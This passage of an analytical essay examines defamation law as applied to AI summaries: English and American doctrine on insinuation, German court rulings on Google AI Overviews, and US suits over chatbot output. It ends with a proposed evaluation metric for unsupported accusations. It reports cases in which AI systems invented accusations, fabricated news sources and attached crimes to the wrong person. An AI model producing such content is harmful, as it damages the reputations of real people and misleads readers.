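English courts also start with what a reasonable reader would understand, but they have a clearer way of describing how serious an accusation is. In *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (House of Lords, 1963), a newspaper had reported that the police fraud squad was inquiring into a company and its chairman. The judges held that the report could not mean that the company and chairman were guilty of fraud, because a sensible reader doesn't assume that everyone under investigation is guilty. The report could still damage them by suggesting that there was reason to suspect them.

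Later judges turned this distinction into a scale. The Court of Appeal set out three levels in *Chase v News Group Newspapers* (2002), a case about a newspaper report that a nurse was under investigation over the deaths of patients. The table gives a sentence about Norvale for each level.

| Meaning | Example |
|---|---|
| The subject is guilty | "Norvale changed its auditor in March to conceal a €4 million loss." |
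| There are reasonable grounds to suspect the subject | "There is good reason to suspect that Norvale changed its auditor to conceal a €4 million loss." |
| There are grounds to investigate the subject | "Regulators should ask why Norvale changed its auditor two months before reporting a €4 million loss." |

D is at the top of the scale. C probably belongs in the middle, although some readers would take it as an accusation of guilt. B is at the bottom, if it is on the scale at all. The article about Stepanov would also rank low because, as Feinman read it, it suggested only that a bank should have reported a payment.

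The levels affect what a publisher has to prove. In England, the defendant has the burden of proving that the accusation is true, so a newspaper that alleges guilt must prove guilt, while one that alleges reasonable suspicion must prove that there were reasonable grounds for it. Hedging lowers the level of an accusation without removing it. An evaluator could use the same scale to grade the severity of unsupported accusations in summaries.

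English judges assume that the ordinary reader isn't naive and can read between the lines, but isn't "avid for scandal" and doesn't choose a discreditable meaning when other meanings are equally available. Because B also has an innocent reading (the new auditor found the loss), this reader would have some reason not to infer a cover-up.

### Repeating an accusation

English law also has a repetition rule, under which someone who repeats an accusation is generally treated as having made it. "A former director says that Norvale changed its auditor to hide a loss" would normally have the same meaning in court as D. To defend it as true, a publisher would have to prove that Norvale had hidden the loss, not just that the former director had said so.

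The rule exists because readers tend to believe an accusation even if a newspaper attributes it to someone else. Without the rule, a publisher could spread any rumour without liability by adding "sources say". English law softens the rule with defences, including ones for fair and accurate reports of court proceedings and for some reporting in the public interest.

American law began with the same principle, but Hall explains that courts have severely limited it because it would discourage the press from reporting public debates. Most states protect accurate reports of official proceedings. Some courts protect neutral reports of accusations that a prominent, responsible person makes against a public figure. The hardest part of Chapin's case was a quotation from a congressman, who hoped the charity's reported costs were true and added that nobody "should line their pockets" from the sentiments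 of the season. Hall thought the quotation came closer to alleging wrongdoing than anything else in the article, but he considered it newsworthy that a member of Congress had said it.

In England, publishing a summary could be defamatory even if it faithfully attributes the accusation to the former director. An evaluator who applied the repetition rule strictly would therefore penalize a summarizer for accurately reporting what was in its source.

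### How actual readers respond

When judges decide what a reasonable reader could understand, they usually don't ask any readers. Experiments suggest that hints influence people more easily than some judges assume. In *Incrimination Through Innuendo*, Wegner and colleagues (1981) had people read headlines about political candidates and then rate the candidates. Some headlines asserted something discreditable, such as a link with the Mafia, while others asked whether it was true, denied it or reported something neutral. The questions damaged the candidates almost as much as the assertions. Even the denials left a worse impression than the neutral headlines.

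Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, offered an explanation similar to Grice's. People know that a speaker normally has a reason for asking a question, so observers may infer that the questioner has some evidence and treat the question itself as support for what it implies. The answer can mislead them further, because the person answering tries to cooperate with the questioner.

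The experiment on headlines doesn't disprove Hall's view that "inquiry itself, however embarrassing or unpleasant to its subject, is not accusation", though these findings seem to conflict with it. Someone can think less of a candidate after reading a question without taking the question as an assertion, so a text can harm someone without accusing them of anything. The participants also had little besides a headline to read, whereas readers of the Inquirer could see the figures behind the reporter's questions.

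In *Aboutaam v. Dow Jones & Company* (2020), another New York case, an antiquities dealer claimed that a Wall Street Journal article implied he was helping to finance the Islamic State. The court rejected the claim, partly because text next to a picture of a missing ring said that no dealer was implicated in its disappearance. A clear denial can cancel an implicature, as Grice's theory predicts, but the headline experiment suggests that it may not fully repair the subject's reputation. The two situations differ, however, because a headline saying that a candidate has no link with the Mafia may introduce a suspicion the reader never had, while the Journal's readers had already met the suspicion in the article's headline.

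The dealer had also offered the court a survey of readers. The judges refused to consider it because they regarded the article's meaning as a legal question. They added that the survey's introduction was "highly prejudicial," so the people who took it were not the reasonable readers that the test requires. An evaluator can still survey readers but should avoid prejudicing them. For example, it would be better to ask people what they think happened at Norvale than whether B "accuses Norvale of a cover-up," which would suggest the answer.

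The legal standard partly reflects a view of how people ought to read. Hall wrote that a "fair-minded reader" would accept Chapin's reason for refusing an interview, and English judges exclude the reader who is looking for scandal. Such limits are sensible when a writer may have to pay damages, but suspicious readers also decide whom to trust and where to spend their money. Mikva cited a rule that takes some account of these readers. It says a statement can be defamatory if it lowers someone in the eyes of a "substantial, respectable group", even a minority. If a third of B's readers came to believe that Norvale had hidden its loss, an average or majority verdict would conceal most of the damage.

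## Court cases about AI summaries

The rules on implied accusations grew up around human authors, whom lawyers can question about what they meant. Since 2023, people and companies have also sued over text that AI systems wrote about them. The case closest to an invented motive is German. Two publishers objected to Google's AI Overviews about them, and the Munich I Regional Court ruled mostly in their favour on 28 May 2026. The published judgment, LG München I (2026), reproduces both overviews, so readers can check the court's reasoning against the text in dispute. (LG stands for Landgericht, a regional court.)

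### The two overviews

The first publisher is a house with 12 imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The second is its subsidiary, which mainly publishes books and magazines about technology and history. On 20 January 2026, a search for the shop's name together with the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) produced an AI Overview that began with "Ja" (yes). According to the overview, the publisher was known for dubious business practices. The overview listed features of the "alleged scam", such as customers ending up in paid subscriptions without knowing it and nobody answering their letters. It ended with advice, such as not to pay unjustified demands. A second search six days later produced a shorter overview that also began with "yes".

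Google's own autocomplete had suggested the accusing word "Betrugsmasche" ("scam") to people who typed the shop's name. In the experiment on UFO sightings and similar correlations, a false hint made models more likely to write causal headlines. A search term that presupposes a scam may work in the same way.

According to the opening paragraph of the first overview, the firm often changed its names and URLs. That paragraph gave no reason, but according to a bullet point further down, the firm operated under different names "um eine Zuordnung zu erschweren" (to make identification harder). The bullet point gave four examples: Medienverlag 24, SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH, GeraMont Verlag and VGBahn. The publishers denied any connection with the first two, and the court accepted this.

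These examples suggest how the motive could have arisen. If a system mistakes several unrelated businesses for one, that business will seem to have a surprising number of names, and concealment is an easy explanation. This is conjecture, since the judgment doesn't record how Google's software produced the text. A publishing house with 12 imprints also has an innocent reason to use several names, but that reason appears in neither the overview nor the court's reasoning.

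### Why Google was responsible for the text

Google mainly argued that it only runs a search engine. German law distinguishes between people who violate someone's rights directly, by making a statement or adopting another person's statement as their own, and people who only contribute to the violation. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, puts ordinary search engines in the second group. They don't have to check the pages they list, and must act only when someone alerts them to an obvious violation.

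LG München I put the overviews in the first group. In paragraph 34, the judges relied on the form of the text, which answered the search with a "yes", summarized the results in its own words, and arranged them under headings that the linked pages didn't have. Only Google could influence the algorithms that produced the text.

By itself, that argument would make almost every abstractive summary the provider's own statement. The judges' narrower reason, which they introduced with "above all" in paragraph 35, was that the overviews contained claims missing from the search results. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other business or alleged that they frequently switched names. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about a different business, and that page didn't mention the publishers.

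A faithfulness metric makes the same comparison, but the judges used it to decide who had made the statement. If no linked page contained the claim, Google couldn't be passing on someone else's words. The judges later considered, as a separate question, whether the claim was true.

The judges also used this comparison to answer Google's argument that it couldn't check everything on the web. A search engine has no contact with the people who write the pages it lists, so it often can't tell whether they are truthful. In paragraph 39, the judges pointed out that Google could at least compare an overview with its source pages, which requires no contact with anyone. They added that people need search engines to use the internet but can manage without AI summaries.

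Google also argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The judges accepted in paragraph 43 that users might be able to do this, but held that a reader's ability to disprove a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, because some people read only the headline. An overview is likewise complete in itself, and the two in this case contained no warning that they might be unreliable. The judges added that an overview would lose much of its usefulness if users had to check every link.

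Another reason was that the people an overview describes can't sue whoever wrote the linked pages over an accusation those pages don't contain. If the search company had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false accusation that took some effort to disprove.

The judges left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains. They didn't need to decide this, because the publishers had complained on 2 February, by letter and email and then through Google's online form. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Some later versions included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious business mentioned in similar contexts, so the software was able to distinguish between them.

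The judges didn't have to ask what the software intended. An injunction of this kind doesn't require fault, and under German law a statement means what an unprejudiced and reasonable audience would understand by it, whatever the speaker privately intended. This avoids the difficulty of applying Grice's theory to a summarizer that may not mean anything.

### An opinion based on untrue facts

German courts protect opinions more than statements of fact, so the judges classified each claim before ruling on it. They regarded the claim that the publishers were known for dubious practices as an opinion, because the word "dubious" (unseriös) is an evaluation that can't be separated from the rest of the sentence. Opinions don't have to be reasonable or well founded to be protected, but a court weighs them against the subject's reputation and considers whether they have a factual basis.

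The court, LG München I, found in paragraphs 57 to 65 that this opinion rested mainly on the supposed link with the other businesses. The publishers had submitted a sworn statement denying the link, and Google had no specific evidence against it. The opinion therefore had a false basis and deserved little protection.

The judges gave it even less weight because a machine had produced it. Google can invoke freedom of expression in Germany, but an algorithm's output doesn't express anyone's personal beliefs, and the judges saw AI search mainly as a commercial activity. If other courts agree, a summarizer's guess about a motive will get less protection than a columnist's. Posner said that anyone may speculate about a person's motives, but he was referring to an author who had drawn his own conclusion.

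The claim about subscription traps failed for a similar reason. Google had submitted customer reviews to support it, but the judges found that the reviewers complained about poor service and the handling of subscriptions and orders. None of them described signing up for a subscription without knowing it. If the overview drew on these reviews, it turned complaints about service into an accusation of deception.

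### The claim about changing names

In paragraphs 78 to 82, the judges considered the claim about name changes together with three others: that the publishers demanded payment from customers who had already paid, failed to unlock digital content customers had bought, and were impossible to reach. They held that all four were provable statements of fact and could seriously damage a business.

Because of the second finding, Google had to show that the publishers had done these things. Normally, someone who wants an injunction has to show that the statement is untrue. But for damaging factual claims, German civil courts borrow a rule from criminal defamation law and place the burden on the person who made the claim. Because the proceedings were urgent, Google had to meet only a reduced standard of proof, but the judges held that it hadn't.

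Google had cited forum posts in which customers complained about unjustified reminders, late deliveries and changes in the publishers' names and URLs. The judges replied that comments by unknown users don't prove that something is true, and that Google hadn't shown that a person or its AI had checked them. They said Google also couldn't argue that it was only passing the comments on, because it had used them to make its own claims, which didn't appear in that form in the reviews. On this reasoning, a provider could be liable even for a faithful summary of a false complaint if the summary presented the complaint as fact.

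The judges treated the name changes and the wish to hinder identification as a single claim, which failed as a whole. But evidence for one part wouldn't necessarily support the other. If Google had proved that the publishers traded under several names, the court would have had to decide whether the statement about their motive was fact or opinion.

The general principles in the judgment point towards treating the overview's claim about motive as a statement of fact. Under paragraph 53, statements of fact can cover "inner facts", meaning states of a person's mind, and the overview stated the motive without hedging. However, the judges also cited a rule that a conclusion counts as an opinion if the average reader can see that it is conjecture. "The firm may be using several names to make identification harder" would have had a better chance of counting as opinion. Summary D states just as bluntly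 that Norvale changed its auditor to conceal a loss, so under this approach its publisher would probably have to show that Norvale meant to hide the loss.

It is also uncertain whether Google's system invented the motive. The judges found that no linked page alleged frequent name changes, yet Google cited forum posts about such changes. Both can be true if the overview didn't link to those posts, or if the posts concerned different names. The judgment doesn't quote the posts, so it's unclear whether a customer had already accused the publishers of hiding behind their names. If one had, the overview repeated an accusation without attributing it, rather than inventing a motive. There is good evidence that the linked pages lacked the claim, but weaker evidence that the software invented the motive.

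### The debt collector

The publishers lost on two points. The first was their request that the court ban the claim that they worked with City Inkasso, a debt collection firm. According to the first overview, customers who didn't pay received letters from debt collectors such as City Inkasso.

In paragraphs 87 to 90, LG München I also classified this as a provable claim of fact, but held that working with a debt collector doesn't damage a company's reputation enough to shift the burden of proof. The publishers therefore had to show that the claim was untrue, and their sworn statement didn't mention it. The judges refused the ban without deciding whether the claim was true.

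The same distinction would separate D from the sentence "Norvale changed its auditor in March to save money". Norvale would have to disprove that harmless motive itself, and would have little reason to try.

Arguably, the judges considered the debt collector in isolation. Many respectable companies use debt collectors, so the statement would be innocuous in a business directory. Here it was the second item in a list of features of an alleged scam, where readers would probably take it as a sign that the publishers were pressing people to pay money they didn't owe. The Virginia judges who heard Laura Pendleton's case, about officials' statements after her daughter's death, would have paid more attention to that context.

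### Claims between the lines

The second refusal, in paragraph 91, concerns the publishers' request to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The judges found no such statement in either overview. They thought it was at most a conclusion that readers might draw themselves, and a court can't ban a reader's opinion.

German law recognizes hidden statements, which readers find "between the lines". But the Munich judges explained that such a statement can be unlawful only if it is a statement of fact and the text compels the reader to conclude it. Otherwise, writers would have to anticipate and reject every conclusion that someone might draw, which would restrict free expression too much. The Federal Court of Justice has applied this rule to human authors for years, and the Munich judges applied it unchanged to a machine.

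The result is odd given the facts, so the rule is more useful than this application of it. The first overview ended by warning readers to be extremely careful with Verlagshaus24, because this was "eine bekannte Masche" (a well-known scam) that sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. This is almost the wording that the judges could not find. They may have thought that the sentence described the scam and not the publishers, but they didn't explain this, and few readers would notice the difference.

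Under the German rule, the wording must force the damaging inference on readers, whereas the American endorsement test requires signs that the author supports it. The two tests could give different results for summary C ("Norvale quietly changed its auditor before a €4 million loss emerged"). Its loaded words have a good chance of meeting the American test but are less likely to meet the German one, because they encourage readers to infer a cover-up without forcing them to. Summary B ("Norvale changed its auditor two months before reporting a €4 million loss") would very probably be lawful in Germany, since it also has an innocent reading and nothing in it forces readers to suspect wrongdoing.

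Courts treat ambiguous wording more strictly than conclusions that readers draw themselves. The second overview said that invoices arrived after a telephone call that had "supposedly" taken place and that many people couldn't remember. Read literally, this leaves open whether anyone called. The judges adopted a reading that they considered by no means far-fetched, in which the publisher billed people for calls that had never happened, or had not happened in that way, and they banned the claim as an untrue statement of fact. A plausible reading was enough because the overview had stated something about the calls, whereas a conclusion that readers add themselves has to be compelling. The boundary may be hard to find in practice, because "supposedly" hints at fraud in much the same way as "quietly" hints at concealment.

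### Interim status and a contrary ruling

The Munich ruling is a preliminary injunction, so a full trial could still end differently. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It had already stopped showing the two overviews, but the judges didn't consider this enough because the system writes new text for each search and might produce the same claims again. In June 2026, Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

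Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view of AI Overviews. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected that Google's AI texts named its brands when users asked for cheap imitations. The court rejected the claim. It held that an average user sees an AI Overview as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to create content of its own. It found that the many links in the text make this clear and that Google needn't add a disclaimer. It also said that an answer's content depends on what others have published and that Google doesn't steer it.

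The two courts disagree about how users understand an overview, but their decisions don't strictly conflict. The Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition. To win on trademarks, the perfume company had to show that Google had used the marks in its own commercial communication, which is a narrower question than whether Google made a statement. The company also objected to the brand names regardless of their source, so the court didn't have to consider an overview that had added something to its sources. The Berlin court's reasoning is weakest for an invented motive, because the motive doesn't come from what other people have published.

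The law firm Grunecker compares the rulings in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) and finds the Berlin approach arguably closer to how AI search works. It warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own statement could lead companies to remove too much. That concern is reasonable for accurate summaries of controversial facts, but weaker for claims that appear in none of the sources, because readers lose little when those are removed. The firm also suggests that the Munich court's views on handling complaints may matter more to search companies than the question of authorship. Under those views, a company that receives a complaint would have to check the overview against its sources even if the violation wasn't obvious.

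A third German court has since sided with the Munich court. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes an order the Aachen Regional Court issued on 24 September 2026. A doctor and former professor found that when he searched for his name with the word "Freistellung" (release from duties), Google's AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction to him. He told Google the same day, and a lawyer's letter followed, but Google refused to act.

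The Aachen court adopted the Munich argument that Google could have compared the answer with its sources. It added that Google would have discovered the mistake if it had given the doctor's objections to its own AI. That may well be right for a mix-up between two named people, but it would be too optimistic as a general rule. Even GPT-5 missed many unfaithful sentences in VeriGray, and a subtle insinuation is harder to detect than a conviction attributed to the wrong person.

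Companies may also have a claim under competition law. heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the Frankfurt Regional Court believes false AI search text could impede competition. Such a claim would be of little use to a private person because it protects market access.

### Fabrication: Walters and Starbuck

The best-known American cases mostly involve cruder errors than a false motive. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, Frederick Riehl, who edited a news site about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT correctly summarized passages that he pasted into the chat. When he gave it a link, it first replied that it couldn't open the page, but later summarized a complaint that didn't exist. In this version, the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to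 do with the real complaint, of embezzling its money and manipulating its financial records to conceal it.

The invented complaint included a purpose clause like the one in D. But the motive was a small part of the error, since the theft, the records and Walters's job at the foundation were invented too. The summary should have failed any metric that compared it with the real complaint.

In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled against Walters and for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, because he had received ChatGPT's warnings about its limits and quickly established that the story was untrue. She also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, let alone that it had known the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. Walters had conceded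 that he suffered no actual damages.

Cason and the Munich judges gave different weight to a reader's ability to check, partly because the facts differed. Riehl was a journalist who had the real complaint and had seen several warnings, while the Munich overviews addressed anyone who searched for the publisher and contained no warning. The plaintiffs also sought different remedies. Walters wanted damages, which required fault, and the publishers wanted Google to stop.

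Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He alleged that its AI models had generated false accusations that he committed sexual assault and other serious crimes, and had cited news reports that didn't exist. The following month, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had used developer tools to provoke false answers and hadn't identified anyone the answers had misled. If his account is accurate, the models fabricated both the accusations and their sources, so a faithfulness metric would have had nothing to compare the answers with.

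### Confusion of identity: Battle and Wolf River

In other cases, the system found real information and attached it to the wrong subject. Jeffery Battle, a businessman and US Air Force veteran, sued Microsoft in Maryland in 2023. According to his complaint, a Bing search for his name produced a summary that described his career and then an 18-year prison sentence for conspiring to wage war against the United States. Another man, Jeffrey Leon Battle, who spells his first name differently, had received that sentence.

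In October 2024, a federal judge sent the dispute to private arbitration, as Microsoft's terms of service required, so the court never decided whether this was defamatory. Anyone who has accepted such terms may also have to arbitrate, even if they hardly use the product that showed the false statement to other people.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025, alleging that an AI Overview had described it as a target of a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies but not Wolf River. Wolf River claims that customers cancelled contracts after searching for its name. If it can prove this, it will have the evidence of financial loss that Walters lacked. Google moved the case from state to federal court, which led to a dispute over which court should hear it before either had considered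 the defamation claim.

It is easier to prove that a summary confused two subjects than that it invented a motive, because public records show whom a court convicted or an official sued. In the Munich overview, the confusion may have led to the invented motive.

### Implication

None of the four American cases depends on a hint alone, although Battle's comes close. Each half of the Bing summary was true of a different man, but the summary joined them under one surname with "however", so readers would wrongly take them to be about the same man. A checker that compared each sentence with its own source could have passed both. The case still belongs mainly under confusion of identity because the summary used one name for two people, whereas both events in summary B do concern Norvale.

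The Munich case belongs in more than one group. The links with other businesses came from mistaken identity, while the motive for the name changes was stated explicitly and may have been made up. Only the claim in paragraph 91 raised implication as a separate issue, and the publishers lost on that claim.

These lawsuits are a poor guide to how often summaries insinuate wrongdoing. People are more likely to sue over a false conviction or an accusation of fraud than over facts placed side by side in a suggestive way, and a lawyer who knew the German rule would probably advise Norvale not to sue over B. The person or company a summary hints about may also never learn of it, because an overview can change from one search to the next and customers who leave seldom explain why.

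## How to count unsupported imputations of wrongdoing

To measure how often AI summaries insinuate wrongdoing, an evaluator has to compare each summary in a sample with its source and count the accusations the summarizer added. No published evaluation seems to do this, but several contain useful parts. The procedure proposed below combines these parts with the English courts' scale of guilt, suspicion and investigation. Nobody has tested it, so its thresholds and weights are only starting points.

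### Published methods to build on

The closest thing to a published score for reputational harm is a prompt in *Beyond Refusal* (2026), which has an LLM judge copy out any passage that might harm a subject's reputation and grade it from 1 (little potential harm) to 3 (substantial potential harm). The judge doesn't check the passage against a source, so the grade can measure how damaging an accusation is, but not whether the summarizer added it. An accurate summary of a fraud conviction, for example, could get the top grade.

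Zufall, Horsmann and Zesch (2019), in *From legal to technical concept*, turned German criminal law on insult and defamation into a series of yes-or-no questions about Twitter posts. Annotators decide whether a post targets an identifiable person or group, whether it is disparaging, and whether it makes a factual claim or expresses an opinion. If it makes a factual claim, they stop, because a court would need evidence of whether it is true. Someone evaluating summaries can continue, because they only need to check the claim against the source. People without legal training applied the questions reliably enough, but were more lenient than experts about what counts as disparaging.

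Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, gave these questions to language models. The score averages performance on criminal and lawful posts, and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.5 scored 0.440 when its prompt contained only the numbers and titles of the relevant laws, and 0.716 when it answered each question separately and was given worked examples. Separate questions raised the average of four smaller models by less, from 0.534 to 0.592, and the best of the four did better with all the questions in one prompt. Still, the results favour giving an LLM judge several narrow questions over asking it whether a summary is defamatory.

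### Six questions about each imputation

The unit to count is an imputation about one party. Counting sentences would give misleading totals, because one sentence can accuse several people and one accusation can span several sentences. A summary that says three times that Norvale hid its loss contains one imputation, while a summary that says Norvale hid its loss and bribed its auditor contains two.

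For each imputation, the evaluator asks:

1. Can readers identify a real person or organization?
2. What would an ordinary reader take the summary to say about that party?
3. Is this adverse?
4. Does the summary present it as fact, or mark it as conjecture or as someone else's claim?
5. Does the source state it, attribute it to someone or entail it?
6. If not, does the summary's own wording push readers towards it?

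A party can be identifiable without being named. In *Pearson v Chief Constable of Essex Police & another*, the journalist Allison Pearson sued over police statements about an investigation into a social media post. The statements mentioned only "a woman", and Chamberlain (2026) left it to the trial to decide whether readers would know whom the police meant.

Annotators should write down what a summary conveys before they see its source. Chamberlain read the police statements before the lawyers' arguments to capture his initial reaction. An annotator who already knows that the Norvale item gives no reason for the change of auditor might read "quietly" more innocently than an ordinary reader would. For hints, it is better to ask a panel of readers an open question, such as "What do you think happened at Norvale?", and record an imputation if at least a quarter of them mention it. The one-quarter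 threshold is arbitrary, but requiring a majority would be too strict for a hint.

Under English law, as Chamberlain explains, a meaning is adverse if it tends to lower someone in the estimation of "right-thinking people generally" and tends to have a substantial adverse effect on how people treat them. "To save money" meets neither condition. Laypeople tend to be lenient here, so annotators need this definition and some worked examples.

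Words such as "allegedly" don't always mark a claim as uncertain. In *TJM v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police*, Johnson (2022) interpreted a police officer's email to the armed forces about a serviceman. The email contained the words "alleged" and "appeared", but Johnson held that it meant the man had committed two offences, because the email as a whole endorsed his former partner's accusations. Annotators should likewise consider the whole summary when deciding whether a hedge makes a claim uncertain.

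To decide whether the source supports an imputation, annotators can use Ding and colleagues' definitions of entailment with one change. Those definitions let a summary state a named person's claims as fact, but a summary of an accusation should keep the attribution. For a search product, the source is every page the system retrieved or cited. The Munich judges similarly compared Google's overviews with the linked pages.

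A summary pushes readers to infer wrongdoing if it adds a loaded word, rearranges the facts suggestively or omits a fact that would have prevented the inference. If readers draw the same inference from the source, the summarizer hasn't added it.

Some answers will remain uncertain. Gnadt and colleagues resolved doubts in favour of the accused, in their task the writer of the post. In an evaluation of summaries, that rule would favour the summarizer over the person being described. It would be fairer to allow the answer "undecided" and publish two rates, one that counts the undecided cases and one that leaves them out.

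### Scoring the source and the summary

The English scale can show how far a summary goes beyond its source. The evaluator scores both texts for the same imputation:

- 0: no suspicion
- 1: grounds to investigate
- 2: reasonable grounds to suspect
- 3: guilt

English judges number the levels in the opposite order, with guilt as level 1. The rise is the summary's score minus the source's score. An adverse imputation counts as unsupported if the rise is greater than zero.

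Half-steps are useful because many texts fall between levels. Johnson describes the levels as points on a continuum, and Chamberlain warns against applying them "like a straitjacket". In *Charman v Orion* (Court of Appeal, 2007), the trial judge had placed the meaning of a book about police corruption slightly above reasonable suspicion, which would be 2.5 on the scale used here.

Different people should score the source and the summary, because someone who has just read D will find the Norvale item more suspicious. An evaluator comparing ten summarizers can limit the extra work by collecting readers' impressions of each source once and reusing them.

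### Legal rules to leave out

Four legal rules don't belong in the count:

- The repetition rule. This would normally give an attributed accusation the same score as D, so a summarizer could drop the attribution without causing a rise. Evaluators should instead score how far the text itself supports the accusation, which for an attributed claim will usually be 1 or 2.
- Fault. A summary's words affect Norvale in the same way whatever the publisher knew or intended.
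- Damages. Financial loss depends on who read a summary and what they did next. The same sentence could cost one company its customers and another nothing, so including losses would measure the audience as well as the summarizer.
- Truth as a defence. The count depends on what the source supports, so annotators don't have to find out whether Norvale really did hide the loss.

Because the count leaves out these rules, a low rate doesn't show that a product is legally safe. A publisher could still be liable for a false accusation that a summary repeats faithfully.

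### Scores for the four Norvale summaries

Suppose that Norvale is a real company. The table gives estimated scores, not survey results, for the imputation that Norvale changed its auditor to hide a loss.

| Summary | Score of the item | Score of the summary | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Norvale changed its auditor in March and reported a €4 million loss in May." | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B: "Norvale changed its auditor two months before reporting a €4 million loss." | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
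| C: "Norvale quietly changed its auditor before a €4 million loss emerged." | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| D: "Norvale changed its auditor in March to conceal a €4 million loss." | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

The item scores 0.5 because the order of events and the unanswered questions might make a reader curious, though they hardly justify an investigation. A adds nothing to this, but C and D go well beyond it, so they count as unsupported.

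B is the only summary whose result depends on a survey. Suppose 50 people read the item and 50 others read B. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second mention a cover-up, the gap of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 15 points, so B probably makes readers more suspicious and would count. With much smaller groups, the margin would be wider than the gap.

A summary that adds a harmless motive, such as "to save money", doesn't count. Evaluators should still record it, because harmless motives help show why a model adds ones that imply wrongdoing.

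### From counts to rates

The basic rate is

R = summaries with at least one unsupported adverse imputation / all summaries

The denominator includes summaries of harmless articles. A second rate for articles about possible misconduct is also useful, but publishing only that rate would make the problem look more common than it is. The evaluator should report refusals separately, since otherwise a model could improve its rate by refusing to summarize difficult stories.

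R treats a faint hint and an outright accusation of murder alike. A severity-weighted score can take account of both how certain an accusation sounds and how serious it is. *Beyond Truth Discovery* (2026), which assesses false claims made during disasters, similarly has annotators rate separately how believable and how harmful a claim is. For accusations, the evaluator can multiply the rise by a gravity grade from 1 to 3, like the one in *Beyond Refusal*:

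S = (1/N) × Σ (rise × gravity)

N is the number of summaries, and the sum includes only the worst imputation about each party in each summary. Hiding a loss from investors could be a crime, so it might get a gravity grade of 3. C then contributes 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 and D contributes 2.5 × 3 = 7.5. If the four Norvale summaries were the whole sample and B didn't count, R would be 50% and S would be (4.5 + 7.5)/4 = 3.

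The formula doesn't divide by the length of a summary, because adding accurate sentences wouldn't undo the harm of D. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a benchmark for software that extracts text and tables from documents, follows a similar principle. It applies the full penalty to the first error at each level of severity and reduces the penalty only for later errors on long pages.

The choice of weights can change which system looks better. Suppose two systems each write 1,000 summaries, and all the accusations have a gravity of 1. The first system has 30 summaries with a rise of 1, and the second five with a rise of 3. By the formula above, the first scores 0.030 and the second 0.015, so the second looks better. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. With those weights for rises of 1, 2 and 3, the second system would score 0.120 and look four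 times as bad as the first. The benchmark's developers chose weights that kept the ranking of models stable, which doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of cases at each level so that readers can apply their own weights. Ferracane and colleagues likewise say that the importance of an unsupported inference depends on the context.

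A developer of a search product may also want to weight each summary by how often people see it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) do this for Pinterest posts in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, which measures the share of views that go to posts that break a rule. For AI summaries, the equivalent would be the share of summary views that go to summaries containing an unsupported accusation.

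### Softened accusations and missing defences

One objection is that R and S reward a summarizer for playing down real wrongdoing. If the source reports that a court convicted Norvale's finance director of hiding a loss, a summary saying that the director "faced questions about a loss" would cause no rise, although it seriously misrepresents the source.

The solution is to count falls on the scale as well. The source scores 3 and the summary about 1, a fall of 2. The rate of falls should be calculated only over summaries whose sources make or report an accusation, because other sources contain no accusation to soften. A short summary has to leave most things out, so dropping a minor accusation isn't necessarily a fault. To decide which omissions count, annotators can mark the accusations that belong in a summary before they read the model's version.

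Evaluators shouldn't subtract the number of summaries that understate wrongdoing from the number that overstate it. A system that invents accusations in 3% of its summaries and softens real ones in another 3% would get a net score of zero, despite being wrong 6% of the time.

Omitted facts in the accused party's favour need a separate count. Essex Police later added to its statement that it would take no further action, and Chamberlain held that this was "a complete antidote" to the suggestion that there were grounds to investigate. A summary that mentioned the investigation but not its outcome would raise the score from 0 to 1. Other omissions, such as leaving out a denial, are unfair but don't change the score. Annotators can list the denials, acquittals and innocent explanations in each source, then check whether summaries that repeat the accusation also include them.

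By this count, A and B keep the main fact in Norvale's favour, that it reported the loss itself, while C and D leave it out.

### Why most automatic flags would be wrong

People can't read every summary, so evaluators will probably use an LLM judge. If unsupported accusations are rare, most of the judge's flags will be false alarms. For example, suppose 2% of 10,000 summaries contain an unsupported accusation. The judge catches 70% of these (its recall) and correctly passes 90% of the others (its specificity).

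| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported accusation | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| No unsupported accusation | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,120 | 8,880 | 10,000 |

Only 140 of the 1,120 flags (12.5%) are correct. An evaluator who reported the share of flagged summaries as the rate would get 11.2%, more than five times the true rate.

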